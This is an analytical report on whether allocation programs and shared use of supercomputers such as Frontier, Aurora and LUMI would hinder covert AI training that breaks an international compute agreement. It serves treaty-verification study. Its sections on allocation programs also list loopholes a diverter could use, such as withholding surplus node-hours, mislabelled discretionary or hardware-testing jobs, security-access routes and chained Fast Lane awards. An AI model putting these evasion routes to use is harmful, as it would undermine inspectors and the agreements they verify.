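# Allocation programs and shared use of national supercomputers as obstacles to diverting them to covert AI training

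## What a shared supercomputer is and what diversion would mean

A supercomputer consists of thousands of computers in one hall, connected by a network fast enough for them all to work on a single calculation. Governments pay for many of the largest ones and open them to scientists, so that dozens or hundreds of projects share each machine. The chips that speed up a climate simulation can also train an AI system. If states agreed to limit AI training, a government could break the agreement by running a forbidden training job on its research machine while claiming that the machine was still doing science. Many people could hinder it, including the scientists whose computing time the training would take, the engineers who keep the machine running and the agencies that pay for it. Whether they would be a serious obstacle depends a lot on how such a machine works from day to day.

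### One job on Frontier

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is a good example because its operator, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), publishes its rules in detail. Frontier took first place on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers in May 2022. The laboratory's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer* describes it as a machine for both simulation and AI.

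Each of the linked computers is called a node. According to OLCF's *Frontier User Guide*, a Frontier node has one 64-core processor and four accelerators, which are chips that do many arithmetic operations in parallel. The software treats each accelerator's two halves as separate graphics processors (GPUs), so users see eight GPUs per node. OLCF's *ADMI 2026 HPCC Crash Course* (2026) gives a total of 9,408 nodes, while the user guide lists 9,856.

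Suppose a climate scientist wants to run a simulation on Frontier. Her project already has an allocation, which is a number of node-hours it may use within a fixed period (a node-hour is one node for one hour). The biggest allocations on Frontier come from competitive programs such as INCITE, whose awards typically range from 500,000 to 2 million node-hours. She connects to one of 17 login nodes, which all users share and may use only to prepare work. There she writes a short script that specifies the project to charge, the number of nodes and the maximum run time. The example in OLCF's guide requests 1,024 nodes for one hour.

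She submits the script to the scheduler, the software that queues jobs (individual program runs), assigns nodes to them and records what ran. Priority in the queue depends mainly on how long a job has waited, but OLCF adds a bonus for size, because the US Department of Energy wants a large part of Frontier's use to come from jobs too big for smaller machines. A job of 5,645 nodes or more is ranked as if it had arrived eight days earlier. Her 1,024-node job gets no bonus. No job in the main queue may run for more than 12 hours, whatever its size. A calculation that needs weeks therefore has to run as a chain of jobs, each saving its state before the time limit so that the next can continue from there.

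When her job ends, the scheduler charges the project for the number of nodes she requested multiplied by the job's running time. If the program finishes in half an hour, the charge is 512 node-hours. Idle processors in her nodes are charged at the same rate as busy ones, and time used by a job that crashes because of a bug in her code still counts against the allocation.

What remains afterwards is an entry in the job log. Training slides from the Exascale Computing Project (2022) print one from Crusher, the test system for Frontier: job 108121 started at 17:35:03 on 5 May 2022 and ran for two minutes and 34 seconds. A fuller query also returns the job's name and the nodes it occupied. The name, though, is whatever the user typed, and the charge depends on nodes and hours alone. The log is therefore good evidence of who used how much of the machine and when, and weak evidence of what they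 computed. (Centres can also measure power, temperature, network traffic and chip activity automatically. This telemetry is a separate record, and it can say more about the calculation.)

Frontier's users can also see some of what the log records. Any user can list the jobs in the queue, and members of a project can see their project's usage broken down by person, month and job size.

### Why an agreement on AI would reach these machines

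Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Several proposals for international agreements use training compute as their measure because a large total requires many specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas.

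*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit about research machines. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI accelerator, and its list of examples includes "every supercomputer". OLCF's slides give Frontier's peak rate for AI work as 9.95 × 10^18 operations per second, about 600 times the 16-H100 cut-off, although the two figures may not refer to the same number format.

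Scher and colleagues call these thresholds best guesses, and they wrote in November 2025 that the political will for such a treaty did not exist. A different agreement might set higher thresholds, but it would still be hard to leave out the big research machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows inspectors to ignore a computing site only if the number and type of its chips make a large training run impossible, a test that a national supercomputer easily fails. The paper also warns that combining small sites over a network could erode even that exemption.

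Researchers have shown this publicly. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023), an early Oak Ridge paper, dealt with models of up to a trillion parameters. Training a model of that size takes 24 terabytes of memory, roughly the GPU memory of 47 Frontier nodes. The largest benchmark in *Democratizing AI* (2025) ran at 1.38 × 10^18 operations per second on 32,768 GPUs of Frontier's type, equivalent to 4,096 of its nodes. At that speed, a training run would pass the threshold for the draft treaty's ban in a little over eight days, though a short benchmark doesn't show that a run could sustain it.

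Switzerland has gone further and trained a complete model this way. Apertus is an open language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on Alps, the shared machine of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), estimates the training compute at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times the draft treaty's ban threshold. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers the follow-up project, reports an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours.

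A supercomputer built for physics can be used to train large language models, although Alps was poorly suited to it at first. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes crashing nodes, a faulty graphics driver and storage that slowed down whenever other people's jobs were busy. The engineers fixed enough of these problems to keep training going for about three months on as many as 4,096 GPUs, 38% of the machine's main partition. They used a chain of ordinary scheduler jobs, with an option that Frontier's scheduler also offers. A competent centre can overcome these technical difficulties, so unsuitable hardware is no substitute for an agreement.

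Shutting down every chip that could train a model would be the surest way to comply with an agreement restricting AI training, but few people would want that because it would also end the climate simulations and everything else the machines run. An agreement that lets science continue leaves the capacity to train models in place, so someone has to check how the operator uses it.

### What counts as diversion

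Diverting a supercomputer means using a declared machine for AI training that an agreement forbids or requires to be declared, while presenting the training as ordinary use. The term comes from nuclear inspection. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna centre for disarmament and non-proliferation, defines diversion as using nuclear material covered by a peaceful-use commitment for a purpose the agreement prohibits.

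The European Commission applies a stricter standard to nuclear materials. According to the safeguards glossary of the IAEA, the agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites, the Commission must satisfy itself that materials "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". Under that standard, any departure from the declared use is a breach, even if the actual use was harmless. If the same standard applied to computing, a chemist would breach it by using her node-hours to train a small language model. That would be a matter for her funding agency. It would count as diversion under an AI agreement only if the agreement banned the training or required it to be declared.

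The nuclear comparison is weaker when it comes to what an inspector can count. Removing uranium leaves a gap in the inventory, but a node-hour is gone once the hour has passed, whoever used it, so there is no remaining stock to measure. Misuse of a declared facility may be a closer parallel than diversion of material. Hiroshima for Peace, describing the IAEA's overall conclusion about a country, separates diversion of declared material from misuse of declared facilities and from undeclared activities. A supercomputer used secretly to train a model is a declared facility being misused, and the evidence has to come from records, measurements and people.

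Apertus was not diversion, because its makers announced it and no agreement forbade it. Training in a secret data centre is not diversion either, because the data centre was never declared. The term also excludes training by a government that has openly renounced the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) draws a similar line between three enforcement tasks: stopping violations at monitored facilities, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. Diversion falls under the first, which the paper describes as more tractable because inspectors know where the chips are and can cut the power as a last resort.

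Their confidence depends on a demanding regime of on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. None of the measures they list for monitored facilities relies on the facility's own users as witnesses. Users might add little if the full regime were in place. They would matter more under a less demanding agreement, or in the early stages of a strict one, when a state has declared its machines but hardly anyone can inspect them yet.

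### Who deceives whom

*Objectives, Diversion of Nuclear Material, and the IAEA Safeguards System* (Buechler, 1983), a training text for nuclear inspectors, lists facility operators, individuals or groups, and states as potential diverters. The same distinction matters for a supercomputer, because each kind of diverter controls different things and must deceive different people.

A user can deceive the operator. For example, a team could win an allocation for protein research and use it to train a forbidden model. INCITE welcomes AI projects, so software for training neural networks would not look out of place. The team needs few accomplices and displaces nobody, since it uses only its own allocated hours, but that limit also means it can't easily take most of the machine. On Frontier, when a project exceeds its allocation, its jobs are queued as if they had arrived 30 days later. Beyond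 125% of the allocation, the penalty is 365 days.

An operator has many means of deceiving its users and funders, because it runs the scheduler, sets the priorities and keeps the logs. It can also legitimately withdraw nodes from general use. OLCF, for example, grants reservations, which set aside nodes for authorised users for a fixed time. A dishonest director could reserve half the machine for a fictitious project, but this would leave fewer hours for other projects, which would wait longer for theirs.

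A government could also order the diversion, and the operator could comply. This case matters most for an international agreement because the state is the party that made the promise. The government can probably impose secrecy on staff and give a national-security reason for the missing computing time. It is often also the funder, and the Department of Energy, for example, sponsors Frontier. A funder that a rogue director would have to deceive may then be part of the plan.

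| Who diverts the machine | Other users | Staff | Funders | Foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user | Unaware, and lose little | Unaware | Unaware | Unaware |
| The operator | Lose time and need an explanation | Some take part, the rest are unaware | Unaware | Unaware |
| A government, through the operator | Lose time and need an explanation | Some take part under orders | The responsible ministry knows; a legislature or partner state may not | Unaware |

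The table shows what a successful diversion would require. It would be difficult because the same cover story has to convince users, staff, foreign inspectors and outside scientists. If the operator tells users that half the nodes are down for repairs, the users may well believe it, but the technicians can see that those nodes are drawing full power. An announcement that the machine is needed for classified work might satisfy users and staff, but a government would be very reluctant to let a foreign inspector read it. A false scientific label in the job log could get past the inspector, but it would be less likely to convince scientists in that field, who might wonder why they had never heard of its largest project.

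The audiences also share information with one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists whistleblower programs and open sources, such as social media posts and news reports, among the ways to catch violations. A user's online complaint about a month of stalled jobs can be useful to an inspector even if the user suspects nothing about AI. Some users may be citizens of the states that the diversion is meant to deceive, since INCITE accepts applicants from outside the United States.

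It is still uncertain whether anyone would find out. Scientists already put up with long queues and outages, and staff who notice something odd may have good reasons to keep quiet. The size of the diversion also matters. A run just above the threshold for the draft treaty's ban might need part of Frontier for a week or two, which is much easier to explain away than the loss of a whole season. Shared use ought to help most in the case that is hardest for the diverting state, where it tries to turn most of a shared machine over to forbidden training for months without the machine's users, staff, funders or foreign inspectors finding out.

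## How the United States divides its largest open machines

Frontier and Aurora are the fastest American supercomputers that outside scientists can apply to use. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has 10,624 nodes with six accelerators each. El Capitan, in California, is faster than either, but the Department of Energy reserves it for its nuclear weapons agency.

Scientists get time on the two open machines through three programs. Argonne normally gives 60% of the time to INCITE and 30% to a program called ALCC, and awards the other 10% itself (Martin 2025, *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update*). Oak Ridge uses the same split and has 1,954 users a year from 301 institutions in 25 countries, according to Shankar (2025), who directs computing there. The programs differ mainly in who chooses the projects. This matters for diversion because someone who controls the choice can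 give a forbidden training run an official award and needs to lie only about its purpose.

### INCITE, from proposal to first job

INCITE stands for Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment. Managers at Argonne and Oak Ridge run it jointly, hold one competition a year and award up to 60% of the allocatable time on both machines. (Allocatable time means the node-hours left for projects in a year after maintenance, faults and the operator's own needs.)

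The climate scientist who ran the 1,024-node job would have started her application long before she wrote the script. Suppose she wants time in 2027. She first asks Oak Ridge for a little discretionary time to measure how well her program runs on Frontier. She can ask on any day of the year, and staff at the centre read the request. She then applies to INCITE, which accepted proposals for 2027 from 8 April to 15 June 2026. Her proposal sets out the scientific question, method, milestones, team and hours she needs. If she wants more than 2 million node-hours on one machine, she must explicitly justify the amount and discuss it with the program manager or the centres' directors of science.

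An international panel of experts in the applicant's field then judges the research's merit and likely impact, the team's qualifications and whether the request is reasonable. Technical staff at the centre separately check whether the code is ready and suits the machine. Both assessments go to an awards committee of the INCITE program manager, the directors of the two centres, their directors of science and other senior managers. The committee works from the panel's ranking and gives most weight to potential impact. It also commits 10% of allocatable time to an early-career track for researchers within ten years of their doctorate who have never led an INCITE project. Their proposals go through the same reviews, but the committee considers them separately.

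The whole process takes about four months. For 2026, INCITE (2025) announced awards to 75 projects, 14 of them early-career, out of 143 proposals requesting a total of more than 141 million node-hours. The 2025 awards went to 81 projects, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 81 high-impact projects*.

If the committee picks the climate scientist's proposal, she should hear in November. Every institution on her team must sign a user agreement before its researchers can log in, which usually involves contract specialists or lawyers. The centre also assigns her project its own support staff, who have a background in her field or a related one. Her first job can run in January. She then reports to the program, typically every quarter and at the end of the year. If her award lasts several years, reviewers also check each year whether she has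 met her milestones and whether the scope of the work has changed.

The team with the false protein project would have to get past all these people. Its neural networks wouldn't stand out, since one of the 2026 awards gives a University of Michigan team 1 million node-hours on Aurora to build foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) for materials science. The reviewers decide whether research deserves the machine time, and their criteria don't cover compliance with an agreement on AI. A well-written proposal from a competent team might well succeed. The support staff are probably a bigger risk to the team, since they know the field and stay in contact after the award.

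A lack of published results wouldn't expose the team either, because INCITE lets a company keep its results private if it pays the full cost of the computing time. The project still goes through the usual peer review and reporting, but its proposal must not include proprietary information, so reviewers judge it without the confidential details.

A centre director who wanted INCITE hours for a fictitious project would have a seat on the committee but would share the decision with managers from the other laboratory. All of them can see how the panel ranked the proposals, so the director would have to justify promoting a weak or unknown project. A director would probably have little reason to try this, because the other two programs offer easier ways to get machine time.

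### Time for the Department's own priorities

The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) is named after Advanced Scientific Computing Research, the Department of Energy office that funds the centres. The program receives between 10% and 30% of allocatable time on each of four machines: Frontier, Aurora, Polaris (a smaller machine at Argonne), and Perlmutter at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley. For July 2026 to June 2027, the Department of Energy's *Call for Proposals* estimates that ALCC will have 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora. In the previous round, the Department of Energy (2025) awarded over 38 million node-hours across the four machines to 56 projects.

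ALCC favours risky research with a high potential payoff in areas close to the Department of Energy's mission. It also supports responses to national emergencies and projects that bring new groups of researchers to large machines. The Department's *Proposal Submission Information* requires applicants to provide a description of their code or a link to it, the planned production runs, the number of nodes per run, the expected running time, a table of milestones and the name of the official who sponsors the research. An inspector with access to this paperwork could compare it with the job log.

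Department program managers, outside scientists and specialists in high-performance computing read the proposals. Experts at Argonne, Oak Ridge and NERSC assess the computational side. A working group made up of the ALCC program manager, program managers from across the Department, and ASCR's leadership makes the final choice. They consider the reviewers' comments and the priorities of their own offices.

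A government that ordered a diversion would probably find ALCC the most convenient of the three programs. Officials could award the hours to a project they described as a response to a national emergency, which would explain both the hurry and the lack of detail. But outside reviewers would expect to see the proposal, and if the Department bypassed them, program managers in other offices might ask why. The Department also publishes a list of ALCC awards, so the project would need a title and a lead scientist that people in the field found believable.

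The Department can also take hours back from projects that are slow to use them. On 1 November 2026 and 1 March 2027, a percentage of the unused hours returns to ALCC for other projects. Under a similar rule, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility can withdraw time from INCITE projects at the start of the fifth and ninth months of their year, and from ALCC projects after the seventh month, according to its *2024 Operational Assessment Report*. Its staff first contact a slow project and try to fix whatever is holding it up, such as a bug or trouble moving data.

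These rules exist to keep hours from going to waste, but they would also help an official take machine time with fewer complaints. Projects that lose hours have fallen behind, and everyone knew the rule beforehand, so their teams would have less reason to complain than a team whose simulations were stopped halfway through. The official would still have to account for where the hours went, because other projects expect to receive them.

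A project that runs ahead of schedule can grow well beyond the plan its outside reviewers approved without any outsider reading a new proposal. During the first 11 months of its year, an INCITE or ALCC project at Argonne that has exhausted its award can keep running large jobs in the normal queue until it has used 125% of that award. To go further, its team sends the centre a brief description of what it hopes to achieve, and two staff committees and the management decide. In 2024 Argonne gave some of its INCITE projects on Polaris 900,000 node-hours on top of the target of 2.5 million for the whole program.

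### Discretionary time

The remaining 10% is discretionary time, which each centre awards throughout the year. At Argonne, an allocations committee reviews requests and awards time every quarter. Its members come from operations, user support and the Catalyst team, the staff scientists who work with projects, and they consult colleagues when necessary. Argonne does not mention outside reviewers in its description of the process.

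Many of these awards are for modest purposes, such as the tests an INCITE applicant needs, but the permitted purposes are broad. Argonne has a category for "strategic science" and another for internal work, which includes diagnostics and software tests. Oak Ridge supports partnerships that advance the strategic aims of the laboratory and the Department. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average discretionary award on Frontier was roughly 28,800 node-hours, but a few projects received 500,000 or more. Awards usually last a year or less and can be extended.

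An operator who wanted to divert computing time would find the discretionary program the easiest to misuse, because the staff who award the time also run the machine. But discretionary jobs at Argonne have lower priority than INCITE and ALCC jobs, so a very large one could wait a long time. Argonne makes exceptions for certain internal projects, such as those that help it accept new hardware. A dishonest manager could label a training run as hardware testing and claim the same exception until the engineers who do the real testing noticed.

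A centre can also allocate time outside the three programs if the Department agrees. In late 2023 Oak Ridge decided to keep Summit, the machine it had used before Frontier, for a year beyond its planned retirement. Neither INCITE nor ALCC had offered time on Summit for 2024, so the centre created a program called SummitPLUS. ASCR approved it in September, applications closed at the end of October, and the winners heard in December. Experts reviewed 169 proposals, and 108 projects received time. SummitPLUS shows that the Department and a centre can assign a whole supercomputer under new rules in about four months, but it was public and properly reviewed, so it doesn't show that a secret program would work.

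### Agreed shares and delivered hours

Each year the Department asks the centres whether they kept to the agreed division, and the centres answer in a published assessment. Frontier came very close in 2024. Abraham and colleagues report shares of 61.8% for INCITE, 28.1% for ALCC and 10.1% for discretionary projects, though elsewhere in the same assessment the figures are 63%, 27% and 10%. Most of the difference probably comes from January 2025, when Oak Ridge let INCITE projects that had not been renewed run for a thirteenth month.

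Polaris was a long way off. INCITE projects used 2,555.7 thousand node-hours there in 2024, ALCC projects 601.6 thousand and discretionary projects 966.2 thousand.

| Machine and period | INCITE | ALCC | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed division | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Frontier, 2024 | 61.8% | 28.1% | 10.1% |
| Polaris, 2024 | 62.0% | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| Aurora, first year of science | 47.7% | 10.5% | 41.8% |

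Discretionary projects took more than twice their nominal share of Polaris because ALCC projects left time unused. The ALCC projects used less than half of the roughly 1.304 million node-hours they were awarded for the year. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility says that researchers were busy on other machines, some codes weren't ready, and some teams had changed their priorities. The facility had awarded discretionary projects 2.855 million node-hours, far more than 10% of the machine, because it expected them to leave much of that time unused.

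Argonne still describes its allocation as consistent with the Department's policy, which is fair, because the policy governs what the centre awards and can't force anyone to run jobs. But because use can differ from awards, the 10% figure is a poor test for diversion. An inspector who treated it as a ceiling would have raised a false alarm over Polaris, while one who accepted 23% as normal could have missed the diversion of about an eighth of the machine's delivered time. Polaris is much smaller than Frontier, though, and demand for it may have been unusually weak, so Frontier is probably the better guide to a flagship machine in regular service.

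New machines can depart further from the agreed split. Martin lists 19.8 million node-hours for the Early Science Program in Aurora's first year, compared with 22.6 million for INCITE and 5 million for ALCC. The program served 19 teams that had spent years preparing their software for Aurora. Martin groups it with discretionary time, which puts the discretionary share at 42% before counting any smaller awards. The program was not secret, but a machine's first year would be a good time to hide an unusual project, because nobody yet knows what normal use looks like.

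These percentages are shares of the hours that a centre promises, which are fewer than the hours the machine can supply. Oak Ridge committed 38.8 million node-hours on Frontier to INCITE for 2024. If that was exactly 60% of allocatable time, the total was about 65 million. ALCC's estimate of 20 million for 2026–27 suggests a similar total if it represents the full 30%. Frontier was actually available for 83.6 million node-hours in 2024, and jobs used 72.5 million.

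On these figures, Oak Ridge could have withheld roughly 19 million node-hours, or 23% of Frontier's available time, and still supplied everything it had planned to allocate. The margin exists because nobody knows in January how often the machine will break down, and users benefit from it when things go well. By the end of January 2025, INCITE projects had received 112% of their 2024 awards, helped by Oak Ridge's decision to lift the usual queue penalty from October for INCITE projects that had used between 100% and 125% of their time. Had the surplus gone to a covert training run instead, users would have noticed longer waits, but few could have said that the centre had broken its promise to them. This is a real weakness in the idea that shared use protects a machine. Its seriousness depends on how much of the surplus comes in blocks large enough to train a model, since some of it consists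 of nodes standing idle between jobs.

The two centres also keep their accounts differently. Argonne charges its internal work to discretionary time, while Oak Ridge leaves staff and vendor projects out of its figures for the three programs. For Frontier, those figures add up to about 69 million node-hours, 3.5 million fewer than the total for all jobs run in 2024. The difference is only a rough estimate of staff and vendor use, because the two totals don't cover exactly the same months. An inspector would want the full job log, because checking only the three programs would miss staff and vendor jobs.

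### Other American programs

INCITE does not allocate time on Perlmutter. ALCC allocates its usual 10% to 30% of the machine's time, and most of the rest goes to research that the Department of Energy's science offices already support. Government program managers therefore have more influence over who uses Perlmutter than over who uses Frontier. ACCESS, a National Science Foundation program, covers machines run mostly by universities. Researchers can get a small amount of time on these machines by submitting a short description of their work, while a panel reviews the largest requests.

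The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot pools computing from government agencies and companies for AI research and teaching. Argonne contributes time on its AI Testbed, a set of specialised AI machines. Many NAIRR users train AI models, so a training job would attract less attention there than on a machine that mostly runs climate and physics simulations.

Oak Ridge has divided its newest machine differently. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that Lux opened to scientific users in November 2026 with about 3.5 million node-hours a year. Around half support the Genesis Mission, the Department's effort to speed up science with AI, and the rest are available to AMD, the Department's chip-company partner in the project. Lux is small next to Frontier, with just over 500 nodes according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD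 grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). If the Department divided a much larger machine the same way, two organisations would control all of its time, and far fewer independent scientists would be waiting in the queue and able to notice if some of that time were diverted.

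## How Europe and other countries divide theirs

The US Department of Energy pays for Frontier and Aurora and decides how their computing time is split between the programs that award it. No single government has that much control over most of Europe's largest research machines. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body founded in 2018 and based in Luxembourg, buys them jointly with the countries that host them. Its machines include LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and JUPITER in Germany. *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (Pelegrin, 2026) lists the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members as the members of EuroHPC's governing board.

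If a government wanted to divert one of these machines, its foreign partners would have a legal claim to part of the machine's computing time. How much that would hinder the government depends on which hours the partners control.

### Two shares of one machine

The Joint Undertaking's 2021 founding regulation, available on EUR-Lex, bases its share of computing time on the EU's share of the funding. If the EU pays 40% of a large machine's lifetime cost, the Joint Undertaking gets 40% of the time. Its share is capped at 50% on high-end machines and 35% on mid-range ones. The host country gets the rest, and joint hosts agree among themselves how to divide it. The European share tends to be close to the maximum. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* lists it as 35% for the smaller machines and up to 50% for the larger ones.

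The host side therefore has at least half of every machine and nearly two-thirds of many smaller ones. A host government planning a diversion would probably start with its own share, because the centre could still deliver every hour it owed to European projects and only the country's own scientists would lose computing time. Half of a machine the size of Frontier would be more than researchers used for the largest language-model benchmark on Frontier.

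The Joint Undertaking owns the high-end machines and co-owns the mid-range ones, but a national computing centre operates each one. The owner can't see everything the operator does, so the regulation requires the centre to set up a certified audit of its running costs and users' access time. By 31 January each year, the centre must send the governing board an audit report and data on how the machine's time was used in the previous year. The board also monitors how much of the European share goes to each country and type of user.

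Unlike the American system, this gives an inspector a yearly account of the machine, sent to dozens of governments. A host that forged the figures would have to deceive all of them. But the audit covers hours and costs, and the regulation doesn't require the centre to report what each program computed, so a training run under a false scientific label could pass. Also, if a diversion began in January, the board might not receive that month's figures until a year later.

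### Applying for the European share

Suppose the climate scientist works in Kraków and wants to run her simulation on LUMI. She can apply for part of the European share through one of several access modes, which differ mainly in how much time they offer and how quickly. The table combines the 2026 timetable in IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* with the size limits in Maj and Ciżnicki (2025), in *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking resources for Polish researchers*, who summarise the access policy of April 2025. (A core-hour is one processor core for one hour, and a GPU-hour is one GPU for one hour.)

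| Access mode | Size of award | Length | Usual wait for a decision or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Typically up to 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | About 3 weeks |
| Development | Small | Up to 12 months | About 3 weeks |
| Regular | Up to 20 million core-hours | 12 months | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | Over 50 million core-hours | 12 months | 6 months |
| AI for Science | Varies by machine | 6 months | 1 month |
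| Playground (industry) | Small | Up to 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane (industry) | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | Up to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale (industry) | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | Up to 12 months | 10 working days |

She would probably start by measuring how well her code runs through Benchmark access, which accepts applications every month. If the results are good, she could apply for Regular access, which had deadlines on 30 March and 4 September in 2026, or for Extreme Scale access, which had one deadline in spring and another on 19 October. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open* lists only four machines for the largest projects: LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and JUPITER.

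Karasek's *EuroHPC JU Access Calls* describes two assessments of the larger requests: a technical check by experts, including representatives of the computing centres, and a scientific assessment by external reviewers, rapporteurs and panel chairs. For Regular access, an Access Resource Committee of international scientists and engineers then ranks the proposals and recommends awards, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for Regular Access Mode* (2025).

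The governing board makes the final decision on awards. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* shows that the board approved the winners of the twelfth Regular round in July 2026 and those of the eighth Extreme Scale round on 17 November 2026. It had approved the previous Extreme Scale round in April, according to EuroHPC JU. The November decision probably concerned the spring deadline, in which case applicants waited more than six months.

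A centre director in this system has less influence than one at Oak Ridge or Argonne. The American directors sit on the committee that makes INCITE awards, while a European centre mainly advises on whether a project can run on its machine. A Finnish or Italian official would struggle to put a fictitious project through Extreme Scale, because the scientific reviewers don't work for the host and a board of many states makes the final decision. The official would also have little reason to try, because the host can use its own share.

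Winning projects must acknowledge the machine in their publications and submit a report when they finish. Most users must also openly share what they learn, though the regulation exempts small and medium-sized companies doing private innovation. A team that lied about its purpose would therefore find it easier to keep its results private if it applied as a small company rather than a university group.

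Extreme Scale projects account for most of the node-hours in large awards. In slides for a Portuguese computing meeting, EuroHPC JU counted 63 million node-hours for 75 Extreme Scale projects, compared with 26 million for 189 Regular projects and 1 million for 25 AI projects. In *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, Wood (2025) gives a total of about 145 million node-hours for 2,334 projects since December 2021. Most of the additional projects are probably small ones for short tests and code development.

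### AI training as an ordinary use

The count of 25 AI projects is an outdated guide to how these machines are used. The Joint Undertaking has since built a network of AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with data, training and expert help for companies and researchers. Pelegrin reports 19 of them, with 15 new machines designed for AI and a major upgrade to another. Training a model is ordinary work on such a machine, so an operator would not need to disguise it as other research, such as chemistry.

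EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) allows the three industry modes to use up to 30% of the Joint Undertaking's share of computing time and AI for Science up to 25%. If the Joint Undertaking has half of a machine's time, these limits together come to about 27% of the machine's total. They are not forecasts of use, and the Joint Undertaking may have revised them since June 2025.

The amount of scrutiny varies a lot between the AI modes. Playground and Fast Lane give time to eligible applicants in the order they apply. A panel of experts evaluates Large Scale requests, but companies that have won certain European Innovation Council awards skip the evaluation and go to the front of the queue. AI for Science has both technical and scientific review, after which awards follow the order of arrival, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU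 Projects* (2025). Under the 2025 policy, EU-funded research projects can also skip further evaluation in this mode. Reviewers presumably assessed those projects when the teams applied for funding, but they may not have asked exactly how the teams would use a supercomputer.

Fast Lane is the most interesting of these for an agreement on AI. The figures for Apertus, the Swiss model trained on Alps, work out at roughly 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. At that rate, a full Fast Lane award of 50,000 GPU-hours would provide about 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for a run of that size. A small company could thus get enough computing time for a declarable run within four working days, without a scientific panel reading its plans. (LUMI and Leonardo have older chips than Alps, so an award there would provide less.)

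A training run at the treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP would need about 18 such awards. A group of companies could in principle pass a partly trained model from one award to the next, but the staff who support Fast Lane users might well notice that the companies were working on the same model. I expect a government would find its national share far more convenient.

The next generation of sites could further weaken the role of scientists. In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* gave the Joint Undertaking a legal basis for AI gigafactories, which are meant to handle very large models from development to everyday use. Pelegrin puts their size at more than 100,000 advanced AI processors, compared with around 25,000 for the largest AI Factories. A consortium that may include private companies would run each gigafactory. If its main customers are companies training their own models,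 a forbidden run would displace other AI work, and there may be few scientists waiting for computing time who would complain.

### Time without a competition

The Joint Undertaking can also give time to projects that have not entered any call, including initiatives that the EU considers strategic. The main example is Destination Earth, an EU project to build a detailed digital replica of the planet. It has 5% of the Joint Undertaking's time on LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5, MeluXina (a smaller machine in Luxembourg) and JUPITER, under EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024).

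The rules allow all strategic initiatives together 10% of the European share, or about 5% of a machine that the Joint Undertaking and the host divide equally. Destination Earth has half of this allowance and can use the other half until another strategic project needs it.

Destination Earth asked for the time on 1 October 2024, and the board approved the award eight weeks later, on 27 November. In between, the Joint Undertaking's executive director judged whether the request was relevant, the Commission confirmed that the project was strategic, and the director assessed the technical side. A covert project could follow the same route only if the director and Commission officials were in on it or had accepted a false description. It would also have to get through a discussion among the member states. Its secrecy would therefore depend on many people, in return for only 5% of a machine.

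A second route has no such ceiling, at least in the 2021 text. If the EU asks, the executive director must give direct access to initiatives that the EU considers essential for emergencies or for its security and defence. The governing board sets the conditions. Under the regulation, the machines should focus on civilian applications, with an explicit exception for this kind of access. The 2026 amendment adds security to the list of needs that European computing systems should serve.

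A security label would help a diverter because officials can refuse to describe the work. But a national government can't use this route by itself, since the request has to come from the EU. The main risk is that the EU as a whole might decide to break an AI agreement it had signed. The Joint Undertaking's multinational board would then be part of the diverting side, so its oversight would reassure nobody outside Europe.

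### LUMI and its eleven countries

LUMI is the best example of a supercomputer whose computing time is split among many owners. The Joint Undertaking manages up to half of the time, and a consortium of eleven countries has the rest. Finland hosts the machine, and the other members include Poland and three countries outside the EU (Norway, Iceland and Switzerland). Each country runs its own competition for its share.

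The climate scientist in Kraków can therefore also apply to PLGrid, the Polish network that manages Poland's time on LUMI and accepts only researchers at Polish institutions. PLGrid offers one-month test grants all year and invites applications twice a year for full computing grants, which last up to a year. Reviewers look at the scientific merit, the technical feasibility and the team's experience. Maj and Ciżnicki list eight Polish competitions up to 2025, which awarded 47 grants in total and no more than ten each.

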